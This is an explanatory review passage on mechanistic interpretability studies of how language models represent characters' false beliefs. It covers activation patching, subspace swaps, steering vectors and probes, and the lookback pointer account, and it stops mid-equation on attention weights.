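# Moving characters' beliefs between stories to find how language models track them

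## False-belief stories and how a transplant between them works

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can answer questions about what a character in a short story believes, even when the character is wrong. One of the main tools for studying the computations inside these models is the interchange intervention, which many researchers call patching. Researchers run a model on two stories, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether its answer about the character's belief changes as a hypothesis predicts. They generate the stories, which are a few sentences long, from templates. Because patching requires full access to the model, almost all the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, with roughly 3 to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The strongest commercial systems can also answer questions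 about such stories, but outsiders don't have the access needed to patch them.

### The false-belief task

The stories are based on a test from developmental psychology, the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published its best-known version two years later. In it, Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Children are asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble was moved. Children under four mostly say the box, where they know the marble is. Psychologists usually take success as a sign of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, though some doubt that the task measures it well.

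Anyone who follows the story has to distinguish the world state, each character's belief, and whether each character saw the change. The world state is what is true regardless of what anyone believes, which here is that the marble is in the box. Anne believes it is in the box, while Sally believes it is in the basket. Whether a character saw the change connects the world state to her belief. If Sally had stayed and watched, the marble would still be in the box, and she would believe it was there.

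In the plain version of the task, these facts change together. If Sally watches the move, her belief changes, and so does the correct answer. A difference in a model's internal state between the two versions could reflect any of these facts, so researchers write stories that vary them separately. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. They varied whether the character is present for the move, whether the last sentence has the character "think" or "look", which place is mentioned first and which is mentioned last. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. Some versions add a sentence about who can observe whom. If a character could not see a container being filled, the correct answer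 about what that character believes it contains is "unknown".

### Why right answers leave the mechanism open

Frontier models now match people on many theory-of-mind tests, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), though simple changes to the format can still break their performance. Smaller open models vary in ability. Of the 41 that Trott and colleagues tested, 14 responded reliably to whether the character had been present. The best reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with about 83% for human readers of the same passages. On the drinks stories of Prakash and colleagues, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was right 95% of the time without the sentences about who sees whom and 92% with them, while the 8-billion-parameter version was right 35% and 9% of the time. Transplant studies use the models that score highest on such tests, and Prakash's team ran its edits only on stories that the unedited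 model answers correctly. An edit to a wrong answer would be hard to interpret, but selecting this way means the findings describe models at their most competent.

One way a model can answer a false-belief task correctly is from memory. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) point out in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* that false-belief vignettes are common in training text, so a model may reproduce a stored story or a stored template of how such stories go. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) raise the same worry about published test sets in *Understanding Large Language Models*, and say the usual remedy is to write new items. In one such study, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. New wording keeps a model from relying on stored sentences, but does much less to keep it from relying on a stored template.

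A cruder strategy is to repeat the last place mentioned in the text. A model that does this will get Sally wrong when she is away and right when she watches, so it could score well if the stories were carelessly chosen. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, checked for copying with stories in which two people paint an object and an observer sees only one of them. Qwen2.5-3B reached 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter in view acted first or last. On a harder task, about what one character thinks another believes, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 94% when the text contained only one colour to copy. With two colours it scored 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing between them.

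Models can also fail when a story is changed slightly, as Tomer Ullman argued in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one standard task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. If the bag is transparent, the character no longer has a false belief, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the character believed the label. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) reports lower scores on a test set that leaves out or repeats pieces of the story, and some models scored near zero on later stress tests such as ExploreToM.

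Failures are also ambiguous. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container stories a little at a time and traced many errors to a missing piece of common sense, that anyone who looks at a transparent container can tell what is inside. Stating this explicitly corrected many of the answers. A model may therefore fail the task even though it tracks beliefs, or pass without tracking them, so one has to look at its computation to tell whether it does.

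### The parts of the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; in an example from Keller and Eisenmann, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to what is already there, so the vector at a token position is a running total. Researchers call it the residual stream:

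state after a layer = state before it + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward network

The feed-forward network handles each position separately. Only attention heads move information between positions, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a query vector at the position collecting information and a key vector at each position it can collect from. Where the query and key match closely (their dot product is high), the head fetches more of a third vector, the value, and adds it to the residual stream at the collecting position. Sahin and colleagues and Prakash's team both studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 in all.

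Because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, the vectors at the story's tokens cannot depend on a question that comes after them. The state at "basket" is the same whether the question concerns Sally or Anne. The model produces its answer at the final token of the prompt, where it converts the last layer's state into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the answer. Information from the story must reach that position through attention heads at some layer.

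To find out what information a vector contains, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the vector, such as whether Sally saw the move. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, the vector at the end of a story probably also reveals the story's length, which has no bearing on where Sally will look. An interchange intervention tests whether the model uses the information by changing the vector and then checking the model's answer.

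### One transplant, step by step

A transplant uses two stories, such as these invented ones about a marble. In the original story, Sally puts the marble in the basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to the box. In the counterfactual story, Sally puts the marble in the drawer and stays to watch Anne move it to the jar. Both stories end with the same unfinished sentence, "Sally thinks the marble is in the". Researchers replace a state in the model's run on the original story with one from its run on the counterfactual story.

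| | Original story | Counterfactual story |
|---|---|---|
| First place | basket | drawer |
| Second place | box | jar |
| Does Sally see the move? | no | yes |
| World state | box | jar |
| Sally's belief, and the correct answer | basket | jar |

The procedure then goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the counterfactual story and save its internal states. It answers "jar".
2. Run it on the original story without any edit, as a baseline. It answers "basket".
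3. Run it on the original story again. At one layer (say layer 30) and one position (say the final token) overwrite the residual-stream vector with the one saved from the same layer and position of the counterfactual run. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Read off the answer, then repeat for other layers, other positions and many more pairs of stories.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe essentially this procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and list other names for it, including causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. Some researchers call the original story the base or target and the counterfactual story the source or donor.

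After step 3, the vector at the final token comes from the counterfactual story, while the vectors at all earlier positions, including "basket" and "box", come from the original. Attention heads in layers 31 and up can still read those earlier vectors, so the edited answer may depend on both stories, which makes the outcomes informative.

If the answer stays "basket", the differences between the two saved vectors were not enough at that site to change it. The relevant information may not have reached the final token by layer 30, and the later layers may still retrieve it from the original story.

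Suppose the model's answer changes to "jar". The original story has no jar, so the word must have come from the transplanted vector. This means that the final token already holds the answer itself by layer 30.

The third possible answer is "box", which neither unedited run gives. If the copied vector held the answer word, the edited run would produce "jar", so that hypothesis fails if the answer is "box". The hypothesis that predicts "box" is that the vector holds a reference, something like "the place after the move", which later layers apply to whichever story is at the earlier positions. Prakash's team obtained this kind of third answer with drinks, where the original answer was coffee, the counterfactual answer was tea, and the edited run produced beer.

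Even the answer "box" doesn't settle what the vector refers to. It might be the marble's current place or the second place mentioned in the text. A different counterfactual story can help distinguish these: "The marble is in the jar. Anne moved it there from the drawer while Sally watched." Sally still believes the marble is in the jar, but the jar is now mentioned first. If the vector encodes the current place, copying it into the original run should again yield "box". If it encodes order of mention, the answer should be "basket". An edit with no effect would also give "basket", so a careful experimenter would add another pair of stories for which the two accounts predict different changes. Much of the work in this field goes into designing such pairs. As Heimersheim and Nanda stress, a positive result concerns only what differs between the two inputs, and it holds only for inputs of that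 kind.

Negative results need caution as well. If the answer "basket" requires two signals, one that Sally was away and another that the question is about Sally, then copying one of them into a run that lacks both has no effect, because the other is still missing. But if a run has both, replacing either with the wrong version stops the model from answering "basket". The first experiment tests whether a state is sufficient to produce the answer and the second tests whether it is necessary, so they can give different results. Models also contain backup components, which take over when researchers disable the usual ones. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component looked far less important than it was.

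### Swapping part of a vector

Copying a whole residual-stream vector is a blunt edit. It carries over everything the model has computed at that position, including much that has nothing to do with Sally. Researchers therefore also swap a subspace, a small set of directions within the vector, and leave the rest alone:

h_new = W h_c + (I − W) h_o

h_o is the vector from the original run, h_c is the vector from the counterfactual run, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. W is a projection that keeps the part of a vector in the chosen subspace and discards the rest. The formula replaces that part of the original vector with the corresponding part of the counterfactual vector.

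For example, suppose that h_o = (3, 1) and h_c = (8, 2), and that the property of interest lies along the diagonal, so the sum of the two numbers encodes it. Projecting onto the diagonal gives (2, 2) for the original and (5, 5) for the counterfactual. Subtracting (2, 2) from the original leaves a remainder of (1, −1). The new vector is (5, 5) + (1, −1) = (6, 4). Its sum, 10, comes from the counterfactual, and the difference between its two numbers, 2, comes from the original. Swapping either number alone would not have done this, because neither encodes the property by itself.

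In a real model nobody knows the right directions beforehand, and researchers use two main methods to find W. The first is component masking. Prakash and colleagues collected the vectors at a given token position from 500 stories and applied singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary. Each direction gets a switch with a setting between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the switches so that the edited model favours the answer the hypothesis predicts, and it penalizes every switch that stays on to keep the subspace small. At the end each switch is set fully on or off, and the directions still on define W. The team trained the switches on 80 pairs of stories and validated them on another 80.

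*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the other method, distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS rotates both vectors into new axes, copies the first few coordinates from the counterfactual vector into the original one, and rotates the result back. If R is the rotation and P keeps only the copied coordinates, then W = RᵀPR, and the formula above still applies. With the model's weights frozen, gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction also used to train the models, searches for the rotation whose swaps most often produce the predicted answers.

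Geiger's team shows why the rotation matters using a network with only two internal units. The network computes whether two inputs are both true, but its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a blend of both. Swapping one unit therefore gives wrong predictions. If the axes are rotated back by 20 degrees, every swap gives the expected result.

DAS can construct any direction, while masking only picks from a ready-made list, so DAS is a more powerful search but is also more likely to find something that isn't there. Geiger's team tested DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance. In small networks, DAS could not improve on chance. When the internal layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, it could, by using patterns that occurred by accident in the random connections. Researchers therefore score a subspace on stories that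 were not used to find it.

### Measuring the effect

The most common score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of edited runs that give the answer a stated hypothesis predicts. Suppose researchers edit 80 runs of marble stories built like the pair above, and 60 give the counterpart of "box", 12 give the counterpart of "jar", and 8 do not change. The hypothesis that the vector holds a reference to the current place then has an IIA of 60/80, or 75%. The hypothesis that it holds the answer word has an IIA of 12/80, or 15%. Since the same runs can produce such different scores, readers need to know which hypothesis an IIA refers to in order to interpret it.

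A perfect IIA does not establish what a subspace contains, either. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace in BERT, an older language model, that scored 100% as the carrier of whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second search split it almost perfectly into two parts that held the identities of the two words, so the subspace encoded the words themselves rather than the relation between them.

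The flip rate is the share of edited runs in which the answer changes. In the example it is 72/80, or 90%, if any change counts. Many experiments allow only two answers and count a flip only when the model switches from one to the other. If the hypothesis predicts that switch, the flip rate and IIA are equal. With two answers, an edit that made the model answer at random would flip about half the runs, so a 50% flip rate may be no better than chance.

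Both scores ignore changes too small to alter the answer. A single attention head seldom flips anything by itself, and for such cases researchers measure the change in logit difference. In the version that Sahin and colleagues use, it is

(logit of predicted answer − logit of original answer) with the edit, minus the same difference without it

Suppose that without the edit "basket" has a logit of 12 and "box" has 9. The logit difference, "box" minus "basket", is −3, which makes "basket" about twenty times as probable as "box". With the edit, "basket" falls to 10.5 and "box" rises to 11.5, so the difference becomes +1, a change of 4 logits, and the answer flips to "box". If the edit had instead left "basket" at 11 and "box" at 10.5, the difference would still have changed by 2.5 logits, but the answer would not have flipped. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*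 (2023) recommends the logit difference over raw probabilities, partly because it can also reveal components that push against the right answer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) points out that it also cancels out the effect of a component that raises both candidates equally.

Some experiments ask whether a subspace found on one kind of question also controls another. Steele and colleagues express the result as transfer:

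transfer = (observed effect − random floor) / (own ceiling − random floor)

The own ceiling is the effect of swapping a subspace on the kind of question used to find it, and the random floor is the effect of swapping a random subspace of the same size. Transfer is the effect on a new kind of question divided by the own ceiling, after subtracting the random floor from both. If a subspace flips 92% of answers on its own kind of question and 80% on the new kind, while a random one flips 4%, transfer is (0.80 − 0.04) / (0.92 − 0.04), or about 0.86. Because transfer is a ratio, it can be high even when the swap has little effect. A subspace that flips only 20% of answers on its own kind of question and 18% on the new kind, with a floor of 2%, scores 0.89, so transfer should always be read together with the own ceiling.

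### Steering

A related technique, steering, adds a fixed direction to the model's state instead of copying the state of a particular story:

h_new = h_o + αv

Researchers usually compute v by taking the mean vector over many stories in which Sally misses the move and subtracting the mean over stories in which she sees it. Averaging removes most of the details specific to single stories. The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. Sahin and colleagues steer the outputs of selected attention heads this way and subtract the effect of a random direction of equal length. If the chosen direction moves the logit difference by 5 and the random one moves it by 0.4, they credit the chosen direction with an effect of 4.6.

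The two-number example shows how steering and patching differ. Adding v = (3, 3) to the original vector (3, 1) gives (6, 4), the same result as the subspace swap. But adding v to the vector of a story already at (8, 2) gives (11, 5), whose sum is 16, though neither story had a sum above 10. A swap sets the property to a value that the model computed for a real story, while steering shifts it by a set amount from its current value and, with a large α, can take the model into states that no story would produce. However, a single steering direction that works across hundreds of stories is evidence that they share something, which one successful swap between two stories cannot show.

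## The view that each agent's belief has its own direction in the model

In the simplest account, a language model reading a false-belief story represents the truth and the character's belief along separate directions in its internal vectors. The case for this view combines probes with steering. A probe must recover the character's belief even when it conflicts with the facts, and pushing the model's internal state along the probe's direction must change the model's answers. A model that passes both tests would seem to represent both what the character thinks and what is true.

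### Reading a character's belief from attention heads

This line of work goes back to Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), who studied Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is small and old by current standards. Their stories came from BigToM, a test set that GPT-4 wrote from templates. In one story a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers added a statement about the pitcher and labeled it from the perspectives of the protagonist, Noor, and an all-knowing "oracle", whose view is the world state.

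| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True for Noor? | True for the oracle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | the pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | the pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| no | the pitcher contains almond milk | no | yes |
| no | the pitcher contains oat milk | yes | no |

For each attention head, they trained one linear probe per label on the head's output at the final token. Many heads tracked the oracle, the best with 97.8% accuracy. For the protagonist, most heads did no better than guessing, but a small group in the middle layers scored above 80%. Those scores were slightly inflated, since the best head averaged 78.3% over 100 random splits of the data.

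The protagonist's label is harder to read because it depends on a combination of facts. "Almond milk" is true for the oracle in both versions, but for Noor its truth depends on whether she was looking. If a head carried only two separate signals, one for whether Noor saw the swap and one for whether the statement names the new milk, a linear probe could get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. Zhu and colleagues tested their ten best heads against this threshold, and all ten passed, though only narrowly. This is their best evidence that the model itself combines the two facts into something like Noor's point of view.

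They also trained a joint probe to tell all four rows apart. The best head reached 79% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. This is weaker evidence about belief than it seems, because the four rows are the four combinations of the two simple signals. A four-way linear probe can therefore separate them even if no head computes what Noor thinks. This matters for steering because the direction that worked best came from the joint probe.

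### Pushing on the directions

To steer the model, Zhu and colleagues used inference-time intervention, a method that other researchers had developed to make models more truthful. It adds a fixed vector to the output of selected heads while the model answers:

x_new = x + Σ_h Q_h (Att_h(P_h x) + α σ_h θ_h)

Here x is the residual stream entering a layer, and the sum runs over the layer's heads. P_h maps x into the smaller space in which head h works, Att_h gathers information from earlier tokens, and Q_h maps the result back. The last term is the edit, where θ_h is the direction taken from the probe, σ_h is how much the head's output normally varies along that direction, and α sets the edit's strength. Zhu's team edited only the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

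They tried four directions on Mistral and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat: a random one, one toward "true for the protagonist", one away from "true for the oracle", and the joint direction, toward "true for the protagonist but false for the oracle". The last column below gives the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly.

| Model and edit | True belief | False belief | Both right |
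|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no edit | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mistral, random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Mistral, toward protagonist | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Mistral, away from oracle | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Mistral, joint | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek, no edit | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek, random | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek, toward protagonist | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek, away from oracle | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
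| DeepSeek, joint | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

On Mistral, the joint direction doubled false-belief accuracy but lowered true-belief accuracy by ten points. The protagonist direction had no effect, which is a problem for the view because that direction should hold Noor's belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a strong oracle signal masks it. They may be right, but both directions that did change Mistral's answers also push the model away from answers that match reality.

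DeepSeek's results look even worse. Its false-belief accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.74, but the share of stories in which it got both versions right hardly changed and was no better than with a random direction. Judging from the table, the share in which it got only the false-belief version right rose from 10% to 36%. In those stories, the edited model mostly gave the original state as the character's belief, whether or not the character had seen it change.

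A constant push can produce both patterns. Suppose the logit of "oat" minus the logit of "almond" is −4 when Noor sees the swap and −1 when she misses it, so the model answers "almond" both times. Adding 2 in every story gives −2 and +1, which makes both answers right, as happened more often in Mistral. Adding 5 gives +1 and +4, so the model answers "oat" both times, as DeepSeek tended to do. Because the push is the same in both versions, it carries no information about whether Noor saw the swap. When it makes both answers right, it shows that the model already distinguished the versions but was too biased toward reality.

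Mistral's written answers support the same conclusion. Steering corrected 33 of its 100 false-belief answers, and in 13 of those the unedited model had already described the character's belief correctly but chosen the wrong option letter. For example, when asked about a chef whose tomatoes a cat had crushed, the unedited model chose the letter for "crushed" and then wrote that the chef believes they are ripe. In such cases, steering made the letter match a belief that the model could already describe.

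The joint direction also helped with questions other than the belief questions used to find it. BigToM has an action task, in which the reader must predict what Noor will do next, and a backward task, in which the reader must infer her belief from what she does. With the direction from the belief questions, Mistral's share of stories with both versions right rose from 0.26 to 0.33 on the action task and from 0.16 to 0.22 on the backward task. DeepSeek's share rose from 0.31 to 0.37 on the action task but fell from 0.29 to 0.28 on the backward task. On ToMi, an older set of stories about moved objects, Mistral's false-belief accuracy rose from 63.8% to 71.0%, and its score on a broad knowledge test stayed the same. The direction is therefore not tied to one form of question. But a general bias toward answers that contradict reality would also carry over between tasks, and using the direction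 lowered Mistral's accuracy on true beliefs by 18 points on the backward task.

### The same probes in twelve models

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) repeated the probing on 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The probes were trained on the residual stream at every layer. Probes for the oracle's view approached 100% accuracy within the first few layers, and even the smallest Pythia model reached 95%. Probes for the protagonist's view did poorly in early layers and improved in the middle ones, reaching about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Training a model to follow instructions raised accuracy a lot at smaller sizes, by up to 29 points for Llama-2-7B, but very little at 70 billion parameters.

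This layer profile fits the idea that a model first represents the facts and later computes who knows them, but the early oracle result may have a simpler explanation. In most of the BigToM stories that Zhu and colleagues print, the event spoils something, as when a net tears, flowers wilt, or paint ruins a canvas. A statement that describes damage is therefore usually true, and a probe could score well by recognizing words for damage without using the rest of the story. That would explain how a model with 70 million parameters reaches 95%. This shortcut doesn't work for the protagonist's label, because the same statement changes from true to false between versions.

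Bortoletto and colleagues ran two checks on their probes. When they shuffled the labels at random, accuracy fell to chance, and when they compressed the vectors to a few main directions, the probes kept most of their accuracy. They conclude that the models' belief representations are structured and not the result of spurious correlations. The checks make it unlikely that large probes memorized their training examples. But shuffling breaks both the link between labels and damage words and the link between labels and beliefs, so it can't show which of them a probe relies on.

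They also varied the prompt. Putting ten random tokens before the statement or adding an irrelevant second statement lowered the accuracy of the protagonist probes. Starting the statement with "In the end", which should have made it clearer, generally lowered accuracy too. Only spelling out the protagonist's initial belief in the story helped. The accuracy of the oracle probes barely changed, staying at around 95% or above. If these models represent the protagonist's belief, that representation is much less stable than their representation of the facts.

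### Steering with right answers minus wrong ones

For steering, Bortoletto's team turned to contrastive activation addition, which needs no probes. The researchers give the model a story and question p, once followed by the correct answer c⁺ and once by the incorrect answer c⁻, and average the difference between the resulting residual-stream vectors a at a given layer:

v = mean of [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)]

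They then add αv to the residual stream at every token after the prompt. This worked most clearly on Llama-2-13B-chat, where one vector at layer 12 raised accuracy from 84% to 97% on true beliefs and from 56% to 94% on false ones. The share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 47% to 91%, compared with 59% under inference-time intervention. Vectors from the belief questions also raised this share on the backward task from 31% to 87%.

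True- and false-belief accuracy rose together, so this edit did more than trade one kind of error for the other. It is the best steering result supporting the view. Bortoletto and colleagues interpret the vector as the direction for taking another agent's perspective, but they built it by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, so it could also encode a preference for answers that fit the text. They compared the edit with the unedited model and with inference-time intervention, but not with a random vector of the same length. They also ran a control task in which the event changes nothing relevant, but its reported scores match the true-belief scores in all 12 models, so it adds no separate evidence.

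The results for other models need careful reading because the researchers chose the edit's layer and strength separately for each score. For the base version of Llama-2-13B, the true-belief score comes from an edit at layer 12 and the false-belief score from one at layer 14, so a single edit may not achieve both. Pythia-12B, one of the weakest models, scored 44% on true beliefs, on false beliefs and on both together. A model that always picked the same option letter would produce this pattern if the right answer was in the same position in both versions. With inference-time intervention, all three scores rose to 54%, close to what a model would score by always picking the other letter, so the ten-point gain may not involve any reasoning about beliefs.

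Chulo and Joshi (2026) applied the same technique to Gemma-3-4B in *Decomposing Theory of Mind* and tested it on 1,000 false-belief stories. Accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%, still below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The edit corrected 217 answers, so it must also have made 75 correct answers wrong. Because the researchers didn't score true-belief stories, the gain might reflect better tracking of beliefs or just a weaker tendency to answer according to reality, which by itself would move the score toward 50%.

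To find out what changes inside a steered model, Chulo and Joshi trained probes for 45 "cognitive actions" on short texts that Gemma had written. Steering made the probes for perceiving emotions active in more layers and the probes for questioning active in fewer. They conclude that emotional understanding drives success on the task. But they never edited the emotional activity, so that activity could be a side effect of the steering vector.

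### A direction for the word "thinks"

Steering can improve false-belief scores even with a vector unrelated to who saw what. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, built such a vector from the 192 story versions of Trott and colleagues. Half of these end with a phrase like "Ed thinks the keys are in the", and half with "Ed goes to get the keys from the". The right answer is the same for both endings, but across 17 open models "thinks" helped on false beliefs and hurt on true ones. After its initial training, OLMo 2 7B got 56% of the false-belief items right with "thinks" and 4% without. On true beliefs it got 69% with "thinks" and 100% without.

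The researchers explain this by how people use the verb "thinks". Someone who says "Alex thinks Bo went to the store" usually doubts that Bo went or doesn't know, and would otherwise say "knows". A model trained on such sentences may learn to predict something untrue after "thinks", whatever the rest of the story implies.

To test this, Kouwenhoven and colleagues used the instruction-trained version of OLMo 2 7B. They subtracted its final-token state on the "goes to get" prompts from its state on the matching "thinks" prompts, always leaving out the scenario they were about to test. Adding this "think vector" to "goes to get" prompts, most effectively at layers 10 to 12, raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. Subtracting it did the reverse. If the vector had made the model track Ed's belief more closely, accuracy on true beliefs should not have fallen, since in those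 stories Ed watches the keys move. They had found a bias toward the original location, which would have looked like better theory of mind if they had tested only false-belief stories.

### Training the layers that read a dialogue

Li, Shi and Deng (2026) also describe their method in *CoSToM* as steering, though it retrains part of the model and doesn't use a fixed direction. Instead of false-belief stories, they use negotiation and persuasion dialogues labeled with each speaker's beliefs, desires and intentions. One copy of a model reads the dialogue. The researchers transfer that copy's internal state at a chosen layer to a second copy, then ask the second copy a question, such as how much a speaker wants firewood.

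In Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the second copy generally answered best with states from the early layers. Li and colleagues take this to mean that models encode mental states there, which fits poorly with the middle-layer pattern in Bortoletto's probes. But early-layer states still closely resemble the words of the dialogue, so the second copy may be inferring the mental states itself from the text. In Llama-3, the state at layer 0, after hardly any processing, gave 24% accuracy on one negotiator's beliefs, compared with 25% at the best layer.

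The next step is training. The second copy stays frozen, and the researchers adjust small add-on weights in the first copy's early layers to reduce

loss = −log P(correct label | transferred state, question)

At layer 2 of Llama-3, this raised the accuracy of reading the persuader's desires from 51% to 99%. It also improved the model's own negotiating. Human judges rated the theory-of-mind quality of its replies at 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.165 without training. When such weights were also added throughout the second copy, a common way to fine-tune a model, the rating was 0.310. Li and colleagues' method is useful for improving dialogue systems, but it provides weaker evidence about how models represent beliefs, because the training supplies the labels and the information that the trained layers produce may not have been there before.

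### The same push for Sally and for Anne

Zhu's, Bortoletto's and Kouwenhoven's teams steered models with vectors that stay the same from story to story. Adding one can make a model more likely to name the place where Sally left her marble, but the model still has to get the word "basket" from the story. The edit therefore cannot show where the model stores that word or how it links the word to Sally.

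These experiments also haven't tested whether each agent's belief has its own direction. The labels in BigToM distinguish one protagonist's belief from reality, but not one character's belief from another's. A general push toward the original place would make the model more likely to answer "basket" even when the question is about Anne, who moved the marble to the box herself and knows it is there. If Sally's belief had its own direction, an edit along it should change the answer about Sally but not the answer about Anne. A transplant between two stories allows a stricter test, because the researchers can also predict which place the model will name for Sally.

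## The view that models keep pointers back into the story

Prakash and colleagues built their transplants around this stricter test, and they explain the results with pointers. In their account, a model reading a story gives each character, object and state an internal label and stores the labels that belong together in one place, rather than storing a character's belief as a finished answer. When the model is asked a question, attention heads use the labels to find the right word in the story. The team first worked this out for stories in which neither character sees what the other does.

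### Two characters, two containers, two drinks

The stories come from CausalToM, a dataset that the team wrote for these experiments. In the example they use most, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Each question is about what one character believes one container holds, so there are four possible questions.

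| | The bottle | The cup |
|---|---|---|
| What does Bob believe it contains? | beer | unknown |
| What does Carla believe it contains? | unknown | coffee |

The prompt includes the rules for these answers. A character forms a belief only by performing an action or being able to observe it, and the model should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container. The model therefore has to apply the researchers' definition of belief.

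The stories draw on 103 names, 21 containers and 23 drinks. They are plain because a transplant needs two stories that differ in one element and still make sense, and richer stories often stop making sense after such a change. Prakash and colleagues give the example of a BigToM story in which opening a gate releases a flood. If the gate stays closed in the counterfactual story, the flood that follows has no cause.

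The main experiments use Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Each experiment covers 80 pairs of stories.

### Turning "unknown" into "beer"

The team began with a coarse experiment to find where the relevant information travels. In the original story, David and Carla fill the containers, but the question is about Bob, who isn't in the story, so the model answers "unknown". The counterfactual story is the same except that Bob takes David's place, so the answer is "beer". When they copy the vectors for the character from the counterfactual run into the original run, the model's answer changes to "beer".

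They repeated this at each layer and position, and did the same for the container and the drink, each time replacing the right word in the original story with a random one and then restoring the right word's state. The resulting maps show information about the character and the container passing from their first mention in the story to the final token. In later layers, information about the drink moves directly from the drink's token to the final token, where it replaces the information about the character and the container.

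This experiment shows little about what the vectors contain. Copying Bob's state into David's place more or less turns the original story back into one about Bob, so any account in which the model connects the name in the question to the name in the story would predict "beer". To learn what information moves along these routes, the team needed a specific hypothesis.

### Labels for first and second

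The hypothesis builds on earlier work about binding, which means keeping track of which things in a text go together. A model that reads about a green square and a blue circle must not mix up the colours. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models attach matching vectors, which they call binding IDs, to a thing and its attribute. They observed this in every large enough model of the Pythia and LLaMA families. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, later found a small subspace that encodes the order in which things appear. Changing a vector along that subspace made the model assign a different attribute to the same thing.

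Dai's team called this order information an ordering ID, and Prakash's team adopted the term. An ordering ID marks a character, container or drink as the first or second of its kind, whatever the word is. In the example, "Bob", "bottle" and "beer" get the ID "first", and "Carla", "cup" and "coffee" get the ID "second".

With these labels, the proposed algorithm for the question about Carla and the cup runs as follows.

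1. While reading the story, assign an ordering ID to each character, container and drink.
2. At each drink token, store copies of the IDs of the character and the container, next to the drink's own ID. The token "coffee" then holds "second character, second container" together with "second drink".
3. At the question, retrieve the IDs of the character and container it names. Carla and the cup give "second character, second container".
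4. Find the drink token with the same pair of IDs and fetch that drink's ID, which is "second drink".
5. Find the drink token with that ID and fetch the word itself, "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call step 4 the binding lookback and step 5 the answer lookback. Each lookback has three parts. The address is a label stored at an earlier token, the payload is the information stored with that label, and the pointer is a copy of the label at a later token. When the pointer matches the address, the model copies the payload to the later token. In the binding lookback, the payload is the drink's ordering ID, which then serves as the pointer in the answer lookback.

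The researchers suggest that models might learn lookbacks because the story comes before the question. Storing information under labels is then more efficient than working out the answer to every possible question in advance, even though the model has to fetch an ID first and then return to the same token for the word.

### How attention follows a pointer

Attention heads are well suited to this kind of lookup, because they fetch information from wherever a key matches their query. For a head at the final token, the match sets the weight on each earlier token s:

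weight on token s ∝ exp(q · k_s / √d), where q = W_Q r_final and k_s = W_K r_s

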